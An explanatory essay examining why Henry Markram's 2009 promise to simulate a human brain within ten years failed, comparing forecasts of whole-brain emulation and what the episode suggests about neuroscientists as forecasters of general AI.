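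In 2012, Markram planned to address this problem by putting the simulated brain in a virtual body and teaching it. However, he did not explain how the brain would learn, and computers were much too slow for this. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, one year of experience would take 120 years to compute.

Hinton's objection is a good reason to doubt that the finished simulation would have been intelligent, but it is a weaker explanation of why nobody finished one. A simulated human brain that could not learn would still have met Markram's 2012 forecast, and the team never got far enough to try teaching one.

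Some neuroscientists doubted they would have any use for such a large model. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said in an interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted in Futurism's *Oversold Science*, that far smaller models were enough for her research and that she could not see what she would gain from 70 billion neurons. Such doubts help explain why so few laboratories joined what Markram had hoped would be a collective effort.

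### Was the plan ever really tried?

A defender of Markram can reply that his critics stopped the experiment before it had fully tested his approach. He led the Human Brain Project for less than a year and a half, the project then turned to research tools, and it received only €607 million of the planned €1 billion. So its failure to simulate a human brain is poor evidence about what Markram's approach could have achieved with ten years and the full budget.

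That reply is correct for the European project. The project mostly stopped pursuing the approach, so the sceptics can't count it as a full test. Markram also told Mackenzie that he had regarded the European money as seed funding and had perhaps been too impatient.

But Blue Brain continued with the plan under Markram until 2024. In its last year, it was still aiming to deliver a model of the whole mouse brain. It defined "mission accomplished" as overcoming most of the major obstacles to building such models semi-automatically, and said in its own summary that the mission was complete because the team had developed the main algorithms. After 19 years, the project was claiming success in working out how to model a mouse brain. Frégnac reported in 2021 that the project's official end date had moved to 2050.

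Blue Brain is an imperfect comparison because it never had a billion euros or a hundred partner institutions. More money would have paid for more measurements and bigger computers, but the €393 million that the Human Brain Project didn't get is only about 6 per cent of Wellcome's lowest estimate of the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome. Markram intended his method to avoid that expense, but no one has shown that it can for a whole brain.

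Others blame the way Europe chose and supervised the project. Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich who served on the mediation committee, told Scientific American that the "real problem" was decision-making in the EU. According to the magazine, the 25-member jury that picked the winners included at least one neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields. The jury's makeup helps explain why such an ambitious goal won funding. A better jury might have rejected the goal or made it more modest, but simulating a human brain would have been just as hard.

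### Which explanation fits best?

Missing data is the best-supported explanation for the stall. It affected both projects, Markram himself put it first, and simulations of the fruit fly brain improved quickly once researchers had a complete map of it. Markram's rules could fill some of the gaps, but nobody had the measurements to check them across a whole brain.

The lack of understanding was the second most important reason, close behind missing data. It made the shortage of data worse, because researchers could not tell which measurements they needed most or when a model was good enough. It ranks lower because researchers could still build a very large, inaccurate model without that understanding, as the Fudan team did.

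The third obstacle is computing power, which limited what Blue Brain could run. Even an exascale machine still can't simulate a human brain of detailed neurons in real time. But the worm simulation needs almost no computing power and remains unfinished, and by Markram's own estimate the computers of 2012 were already fast enough to simulate a rat brain.

Management and money explain very well why the Human Brain Project gave up the original goal, but they are a poor explanation for Blue Brain's failure to reach it. The learning problem ranks last among the causes only because neither project got far enough to be stopped by it. It would rank much higher among the reasons to doubt that a finished simulation could think.

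## What did other experts forecast, and who was right?

Between 2005 and 2014, several people outside Blue Brain estimated when a computer might simulate a human brain, giving dates from 2016 to the second half of this century. The earliest dates, which have all passed, came from people who extrapolated the growth of computing power. Nobody has yet simulated a human brain in real time, even with simple neurons.

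### Dates based on computing power

After his 2005 simulation, Eugene Izhikevich estimated on his website that nobody could simulate a network of that size in real time before 2016. TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, a report on a lecture he gave at Texas Christian University, gives a more hopeful version, in which he and his colleagues might do it by 2016 with just under a million processors. Nobody had done it by 2016, so his estimate was right but the hope in the lecture report was not met.

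Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 months, gives almost exactly the date Izhikevich forecast. The run was 4.3 million times slower than real time on 27 processors, so running it in real time would have required about 117 million of them. For one million to be enough, each had to become 117 times faster. That is just under seven doublings, which would take a little over ten years from October 2005. In the announcement quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, Izhikevich said the network had produced some of the brain's rhythms, but his forecast covered only size and speed.

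Even matching the brain's size proved difficult. In March 2018, R&D World reported in *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* that existing software could represent about 1 per cent of the human brain's neurons on a petascale computer. IBM had simulated far more neurons in 2012, but with only a few hundred connections each.

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Modha (2009) wrote that a near real-time simulation on the human scale "may become possible" in 2019, and that it would require a computer with a speed of one exaflop and 4 petabytes of memory.

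Both figures follow from the cat-scale run. That run covered about 4.5 per cent of the human cortex, used 144 terabytes of memory and half a petaflop, and was 83 times slower than real time:

memory: 144 TB / 0.045 ≈ 3.2 petabytes

speed: 0.5 petaflops × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 920 petaflops

The exaflop computer did not arrive on time. At the end of 2019, the IEEE Computer Society estimated that Summit, then the world's fastest computer, would realistically have to become ten times faster to reach an exaflop. No machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers passed that mark until 2022. An exaflop was probably too little anyway, since Schons puts the requirement for a whole human brain of simple neurons at about 10 exaflops and one to three petabytes of memory. Modha was counting only the cortex, but he seems to have been roughly right about memory and too optimistic about speed.

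Hans Meuer, a co-founder of the Top500 list, also chose 2019. He told a meeting at the House of Lords that computers powerful enough to simulate the human brain would exist by then, according to Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*. Markram's ten years ended in 2019 too. Modha and Meuer based their forecasts on the same trend in supercomputer speeds, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, and both forecasts failed when the trend slowed.

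The forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, are harder to score. His best-known date, 2029, is for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, which doesn't have to be a simulated brain. His 1999 estimate of the computing power a brain needs is easier to check. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 20 petaflops. By 2019 the supercomputer Summit was several times faster than that, but nobody had a working model of a human brain to run on it.

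### The cat brain dispute

Modha's announcement infuriated Markram, whose own project had begun as a partnership with IBM. He wrote to the company's chief technology officer, copying many reporters, that the cat-scale simulation was "a scam" and an "outright deception of the public". Some coverage called the simulation a hoax. In the extract published in Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009), Markram objected on technical grounds that Modha had used point neurons, "missing 99.999% of the brain".

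Markram was right that the model neurons were simple, but Modha had said so in his announcement, which described them as "single-compartment" models. Modha also wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and the cat-scale one does not chase the rat, and he said that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a thinking system. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain, though describing the simulation by comparison with a cat was likely to cause that misunderstanding. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, which is for high-performance computing, and Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* mentions that the runs helped to test a new supercomputer.

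Markram's TED talk four months earlier also left him in a weak position to complain about misleading the public. Sebastian Seung pointed out in Scientific American that the letter cast doubt on the whole enterprise. Anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and Blue Brain had no clear criterion of success either. Critics later made much the same charge against Markram. The Bend Bulletin's *Bringing a virtual brain to life* reports that one called the activity in Blue Brain's simulated slice of a million neurons "completely meaningless".

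The most useful comments came from outside both teams. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that the field needed an Einstein to supply a fundamental theory of cognition. Without such a theory, he said, nobody could tell whether the basic unit to model was the neuron, the synapse or the ion channel. The magazine added that no one had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water, which is roughly what the Berkeley group did fifteen years later.

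### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the most thorough forecast of the period, *Whole Brain Emulation*, a year before Markram's talk. They drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. They estimated how many operations a second it would take to simulate a brain at each level of detail, then worked out a range of dates by which $1 million would buy that much computing power, using a fast trend from supercomputers and a slow one from ordinary computers.

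| Level of detail | Operations per second | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Detailed neurons with ion channels | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, with the cell's small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

A simple rule reproduces these dates to within about a year. If C is the number of operations per second,

fast trend: year = 2008 + 3.7 × log₁₀(C / 10^15)

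slow trend: year = 2023 + 6.4 × log₁₀(C / 10^15)

Each tenfold increase in the requirement therefore delays the date by 3.7 or 6.4 years. A project with $1 billion could start about 11 or 19 years earlier.

Most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need one of the three levels in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if detailed neurons were enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century. That date is still open, but because they listed what it depended on, much of the reasoning can be checked now:

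- The fast trend was too fast. It put an exaflop in 2019, and it started from Roadrunner, a 2008 supercomputer that cost roughly $100 million, not $1 million.
- They assumed that below some level of detail the finer workings of the brain stop mattering, and said that emulation might be impossible if this were false. Nobody has settled the question.
- They saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate at once. That was too optimistic, as the unfinished worm models show. But they also warned that the worm's neurons were hard to measure and suggested fruit flies as a more promising target, which proved to be good advice.
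- They expected computing power and money for large scanning facilities to be the main bottlenecks. The cost of mapping has been a huge obstacle. They also called for a research push on working out what neurons and synapses do from how they look, and that problem remains unsolved.

The roadmap was wrong in several places, but readers can see where and adjust its forecast date. They can do much less of this with Markram's forecast, because the only uncertainty he admitted was funding.

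### Sandberg's probability model

Six years later Sandberg turned the roadmap into a set of probabilities. In Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He gave each date a range of possible values and had a computer draw 100,000 combinations at random. For the hardware, he varied the level of detail, the budget and the future course of Moore's law. He assumed serious work on scanning a whole brain would begin within the next 30 years and take about a decade. He used a much wider range for the neuroscience needed to turn the scan into a working model, because he thought it was the hardest part to estimate.

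If emulation is ever possible, the model puts the chance of achieving it at 50 per cent before 2064 and 2.4 per cent before 2040. Half of the successful scenarios fall between 2053 and 2080. Sandberg warned readers to take this "with a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses.

He stated his inputs openly, which made it easy to dispute particular ones. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the assumption that the price of computing would soon stop falling. The version Hanson discussed gave a median of 2059 and a 10 per cent chance before 2040. A later version used different data on computing and added a test with no limit on how far prices could fall. Changing the data alone cut the chance before 2040 by a factor of four, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

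Scanning now looks like the weakest part of Sandberg's model. He limited the computing budget to $1 billion but set no limit on the cost of scanning, and scanning was the last requirement to be met in only 8 per cent of his scenarios. Including Schons's figure of $100 billion for a first human connectome would push back many of the model's dates, unless scanning becomes far cheaper.

### The sceptics

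Peter Dayan gave the best-known sceptical judgement during the 2014 protest. He told the *Guardian* that the project's apparent main goal, building the capacity to simulate the human brain on a larger scale, was "radically premature".

Dayan was right about the decade. But "premature" doesn't specify a date, so only Markram succeeding roughly on schedule could have proved him wrong. Anyone who says the same about every very ambitious project will usually be right, even without knowing much about any of them. Dayan did know the subject, and critics like him gave reasons that have held up well, but their record doesn't show whether they could have told a ten-year problem from a fifty-year one.

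The Zurich researcher who warned in 2012 that neuroscience would be in trouble in ten years made a riskier forecast. The simulation forecasts did fail, but the trouble was milder than predicted, and the European Commission still agreed to fund EBRAINS.

The day after the TED talk, the neurologist Steven Novella estimated in *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009) that the hardware would take 36 years, until 2045. He started from Markram's figure of one supercomputer for 10,000 neurons. A brain of 100 billion neurons would need ten million times as much computing power, or about 24 doublings at 18 months each. Novella was right to doubt the ten years, but probably for the wrong main reason, because he expected hardware to be the biggest limit and missing data has mattered more so far.

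### What separated the better judgements?

A personal stake does not seem to fully explain who forecast badly. Markram had the most to gain and made the boldest forecast. But according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he had said in 2006 that Blue Brain "may not be completed in our lifetime", a far better forecast than the one he gave three years later. Modha also had a project to promote, with money from the American defence research agency DARPA, yet he attached conditions to his date. Many of the sceptics had a financial stake too.

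The experts' fields explain even less. Markram and Dayan are both neuroscientists, and Novella, a neurologist, used Moore's law as the computer experts did.

The forecasters differed most clearly in whether they considered anything besides computing. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, observed that most forecasts of brain emulation considered only a fraction of the technologies required, and that the others could hide bottlenecks. Izhikevich, Modha and Meuer based their dates on computing alone, and all three dates were too early as predictions of when a real-time simulation would be possible. Modha at least limited his claim to the size of the network because he knew the theory was missing.

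The evidence doesn't show that paying attention to missing theory leads to accurate forecasts. The people who stressed the missing theory most, such as Olds, Dayan and Hinton, gave no dates. Sandberg's forecast allowed for slow progress in neuroscience, but it will take decades to test.

### Forecasts in 2026

Schons, who led work on the 2025 report on brain emulation, published the most specific current forecast in 2026:

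- An accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young fish's, could take three to eight years and about $100 million. That means 2029 to 2034.
- A convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He allows for ten more years and ten times the cost.
- A human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, or 20 to 50 years after that.

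He expects the first emulations to be generic brains that combine data from many individuals, without any one person's memories. His central date for a human emulation is earlier than the dates in three-quarters of Sandberg's successful scenarios, but his range runs to the end of the century. He calls the budgets and dates optimistic, and he argues for more investment in the field.

Schons considered whether progress in AI makes his dates too cautious. He thinks AI will greatly speed up some steps, such as tracing neurons through images, but not the whole process, because much of the work is physically handling brain tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows.

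Unlike Markram in 2009, Schons gives early steps that people can check. An American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the facilities for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Schons expects an emulated fly or fish at about the same time, and his dates for emulating a mouse and a human depend on it. If nobody has emulated a fly or fish by 2034, the late 2040s will already look too early for a human brain.

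## What does the episode say about neuroscientists as forecasters of general AI?

Markram, a leading neuroscientist, said that scientists could build a brain within ten years, and he was badly wrong. His failure is weak evidence that neuroscience is a poor guide to when general AI will arrive, because his promise was mostly not about AI and his judgement was largely untypical of his field.

### Was it a promise about AI?

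In his TED talk, Markram said he wanted to understand the brain, replace animal experiments and treat mental disorders. He didn't mention building intelligent machines.

Markram made that connection elsewhere. When *Seed* magazine asked him what a complete simulated brain would be capable of, he replied, "Everything. I mean everything," according to the profile TED published with his talk. In 2012, while competing for the European money, he wrote that the brain's wiring plan would inspire "brainlike computers and intelligent robots". He also asked whether it would be responsible to build a virtual brain that combined humanlike intelligence with a million times Deep Blue's capacity for calculation.

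In the same period he told Live Science that simplified brain models on chips could one day control robots. He said they would be much less powerful than a human brain but would "probably be far more capable than any artificial intelligence system or robot" then in existence. According to the CORDIS entry for its preparatory phase, the project would lead to computers and robots "more intelligent" than those of the day. The Technical University of Munich, a project partner, said its robotics expert Alois Knoll saw the project as a chance to improve robots' cognitive abilities.

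Outside observers went further. In 2010, Discover magazine described a simulated human brain as "a truly conscious machine", although the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ* later said that simulating consciousness had never been a goal. Coyne (2011) wrote in *Neuroscience eclipses AI* that biology seemed to be challenging pure computation as the way to understand intelligence.

So AI was part of the sales pitch, but the deadlines were for the simulation. Markram never gave a year for a machine as intelligent as a person, unless the hologram counts as such a machine. The missed deadlines are therefore weak evidence about his ability to forecast AI.

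He did make one prediction about computing that bears on AI. In a 2012 article, he argued that ordinary computers were approaching their limits, that supplying them with enough energy would one day be impossible, and that engineers needed a new strategy inspired by the brain. AI then made its biggest advances on conventional digital chips. These chips use a great deal of power, as he expected, but that hasn't stopped the progress.

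### How AI researchers rated the brain-based route

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts between November 2012 and May 2013, around the time the Human Brain Project won its grant. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to an AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several approaches. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The table shows some of the answers.

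| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models to work out how the brain processes information. It finished ahead of neural networks by only about four people.

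Support for whole-brain emulation varied widely between groups of respondents. Among people who had attended two Oxford conferences on general AI, 46 per cent chose it, compared with none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. These shares imply that the conference group supplied about two-thirds of the votes for emulation, and that only about 16 per cent of everyone else chose it. With only 29 replies, the true share among the most-cited authors could be as high as 10 per cent, which is still very little support.

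The conference group was not a neutral sample, because Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other, and Bostrom had co-written the 2008 roadmap to whole-brain emulation. They included the question about approaches partly to make respondents think about what was involved before giving a date, and they attached little significance to the exact list of options. The approaches people chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

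Most AI experts in the survey did not expect whole-brain simulation to be among the most useful approaches, although many hoped to learn something from neuroscience. They were not much better at picking the approach that would succeed. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets together produced most of the later progress, yet fewer than 40 per cent of the experts chose any one of them. The survey began only weeks after a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

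Müller and Bostrom also published an older poll of AI researchers, taken in 2006 at a Dartmouth College meeting to mark 50 years since the workshop that gave the field its name. Only 9 of 123 respondents thought machines might be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years. But 25 of 89 thought people might by then understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought. The questions differed slightly, but AI researchers seem to have been more optimistic about brain science than about their own field.

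### Copying a brain and borrowing from it

Markram had offered to have a simulated brain talk with the TED audience in 2019. By 2026 people commonly talked with AI systems, and the same kind of system could also write software. These systems are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of data, and none of them contains a simulated brain.

The basic unit of such a network is very simple:

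y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The artificial unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function to get its output. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers. According to the Blue Brain Project, modelling one of its neurons means solving about 20,000 differential equations, with a new step every 0.025 milliseconds. The artificial unit borrows the idea of a cell that combines weighted inputs but omits almost all other biological detail.

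Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, compared building intelligent machines with the history of flight in *L'apprentissage Profond* (LeCun, 2016), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in Paris. He described the brain as proof that intelligent machines are possible, just as birds and bats proved that something heavier than air could fly. The French engineer Clément Ader copied the bat, and his machine left the ground in 1890, thirteen years before the Wright brothers flew, but later aeroplanes didn't follow his design. LeCun advised taking inspiration from the brain without copying it. In an interview quoted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said his least favourite description of neural networks was that they worked "just like the brain", because it leads to hype.

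Some of the borrowed ideas were important. Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* traces key parts of machine-vision networks to the brain. It also credits the Hopfield network, a model of how brains might store memories, with inspiring an early step towards modern neural networks.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, grew partly out of research on how animals learn. Many versions use an error signal:

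δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the program's estimate of the total reward to come from its present situation, and V(next) is its estimate after acting. r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than predicted, so the program raises V(now) and becomes more likely to act the same way again.

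In 1997 Peter Dayan and two colleagues showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in a pattern much like δ. Dayan criticised the Human Brain Project in 2014, but despite his doubts about simulating a brain, he has contributed to ideas that AI researchers use.

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published a program that combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. It learned dozens of Atari video games from scratch, without needing a detailed model of any neuron, and played more than half of them well enough to beat a professional player.

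Copying a brain also probably takes far more computing power than matching what it does, because a simulation has to calculate the currents inside every cell and a machine that only does the same tasks doesn't. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put the brain's processing power at 10 to 50 petaflops in an essay published alongside Brooks's in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*. Markram wanted about 1,000 petaflops to simulate one, 20 to 100 times as much. That ratio is rough, since estimates of the brain's power vary widely and Shashua didn't explain his.

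### A neuroscientist who chose the other route

Demis Hassabis was a games designer who took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because he wanted to build general AI. In August 2010, while he was a research fellow at University College London, he explained his approach in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses and was not interested in how its neurons and synapses carry them out. He thought the method used by Blue Brain and a similar IBM project was "at least 50 years away" from producing general AI.

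That puts general AI by brain simulation no earlier than 2060. This forecast will take decades to test fully, but it already looks far better than Markram's. Hassabis had also trained in neuroscience, so the training itself can't explain Markram's mistake.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind the same year. As McDowell (2026) reported, he pitched investors a two-step plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In 2026 he said the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well", though he was describing his own company and the first step isn't finished. Still, someone who had learned from Markram to dismiss every grand plan from a neuroscientist would have dismissed this one too.

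Hassabis was only partly right about how neuroscience would help. In 2010 he said machine learning had no good way to get from perception to abstract ideas, such as what a city is. He planned to study how the brain does this and turn the answer into an algorithm. Neural networks have since learned from text and pictures to use such ideas, without anyone first discovering how the brain forms them.

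DeepMind's researchers continued to argue that neuroscience could help AI. In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and colleagues (2017) reasoned that it makes sense to study the brain, the one known example of a working design for intelligence, because there are many possible designs and probably few that work. But they also wrote that exchanges between the two fields had become much less common. The recent progress in AI is therefore better evidence for a few old ideas from neuroscience than for the view that AI developers need the latest brain research.

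### One promoter and hundreds of doubters

Markram told critics that Europe had about 10,000 neuroscientists. If just one in a thousand were willing to make a claim as bold as his, that would be ten people, so we can infer almost nothing about the rest from him alone. He was also not a random pick, because he became famous for making the claim and had a project to fund.

Markram didn't act alone, since more than a hundred organisations joined the Human Brain Project. But many neuroscientists joined despite their doubts, and hundreds later signed the open letter. Critics of the science, such as Dayan and Eve Marder, were right that the project was not ready to simulate a human brain.

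Blue Brain's own estimate had changed very little thirteen years after the TED talk. Its FAQ, which mentions work from 2022, says that a human brain is not the project's goal, but that a rough first draft could take "about 10 years" with massive funding and a large international collaboration.

It is harder to say whether the sceptics judged AI as well as they judged brain simulation. Someone can be right that a human brain is too complicated to simulate but wrongly conclude that general AI must be just as far away. That mistake would make their forecasts too late, whereas Markram's was too early. Moving neuroscientists' forecasts to later dates to correct for excessive optimism would make this error worse.

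### What did neuroscientists predict about AI?

There seems to be no large survey of when neuroscientists expected general AI. Only three of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave biology, physiology or neuroscience as their main field, compared with 107 from computer science. The remaining evidence is scattered individual statements, most without dates.

One of the more thoughtful assessments came from Dennis Bray, a neurobiologist at Cambridge, in *Turing centenary* (2012), a set of four short essays in *Nature* on whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. Bray thought that any neurobiologist would find attempts to build a brain naive, since a single synapse contains hundreds of different proteins. But he did not dismiss AI. He recommended ordinary electronic circuits for making machines "ever more intelligent and dexterous", and his advice has held up well.

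His argument about what machines lacked was weaker. He wrote that nobody knew how to reproduce emotion, motivation, creativity or consciousness in a machine, so something important might be missing from the microchip. Programs on ordinary chips now do much work that most people in 2012 would have called creative, though whether a machine could be conscious is still an open question.

The Human Brain Project's spokesman, Richard Walker, made a worse misjudgement. In a 2015 interview with Greguric (2017), *Richard Walker, Human Brain Project*, he said that a five-year-old can recognise a cat in a picture, "which no computer can do". Neural networks were already doing this well. Markram had acknowledged "huge progress in visual recognition" three years earlier, and Shashua had described a system in Volvo cars that learned to identify pedestrians from millions of pictures. Walker's remark doesn't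 represent neuroscientists in general, but it is a poor sign for a project that was supposed to transform computing.

AI specialists are the obvious comparison group for neuroscientists, and their own forecasts were not impressive. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the median among the most-cited authors was 2050. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers surveyed for the first time in 2019 gave an even chance by 2060. Another group, who had also answered a similar survey in 2016, moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076 over those three years, which looks like the wrong direction given how fast AI has advanced since.

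Even a proper record of neuroscientists' forecasts would need careful interpretation. If most of them had expected general AI in the second half of the century, their forecast would have been much the same as that of many of the people building it.

### Where training in neuroscience helps

Neuroscientists are well placed to judge proposals to map, measure or simulate a brain. They can also assess claims that an AI system works the way the brain does.

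Neuroscientists can also tell us something about what is possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Shashua noted that it learns from far fewer examples than a computer needs. So a machine that uses thousands of times as much power or data is not near any natural limit. Developers might still take decades to close the gap, or find that they can build general AI without closing it.

Neuroscience is much less helpful for predicting how quickly AI systems will improve, because that depends on chips, data, training methods and how much companies are willing to spend. Similarly, an expert on bats could have explained to Ader how a wing folds but could not have predicted when somebody would build a light enough engine.

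Neuroscience would be more relevant to the forecast if today's AI lacked something essential that brains have, as Markram now argues it does. In a January 2026 interview, The Innovator's *Henry Markram On Brain-Based AGI*, he said that current AI captures knowledge without understanding it, because it learns patterns instead of cause and effect and can't learn continuously. These may be real weaknesses, particularly the lack of continuous learning, since most AI models stop changing once their training ends. But computer scientists can also work on these weaknesses, and may fix them without copying the brain.

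Markram also has a commercial interest in general AI. He co-founded INAIT, a company that has raised $65 million to develop a "brain-based" version, and he said it had already solved both problems. He gave much shorter deadlines this time, promising a first version of the company's decision-making system by June 2026 and one for "full-scale robotics" in early 2027.
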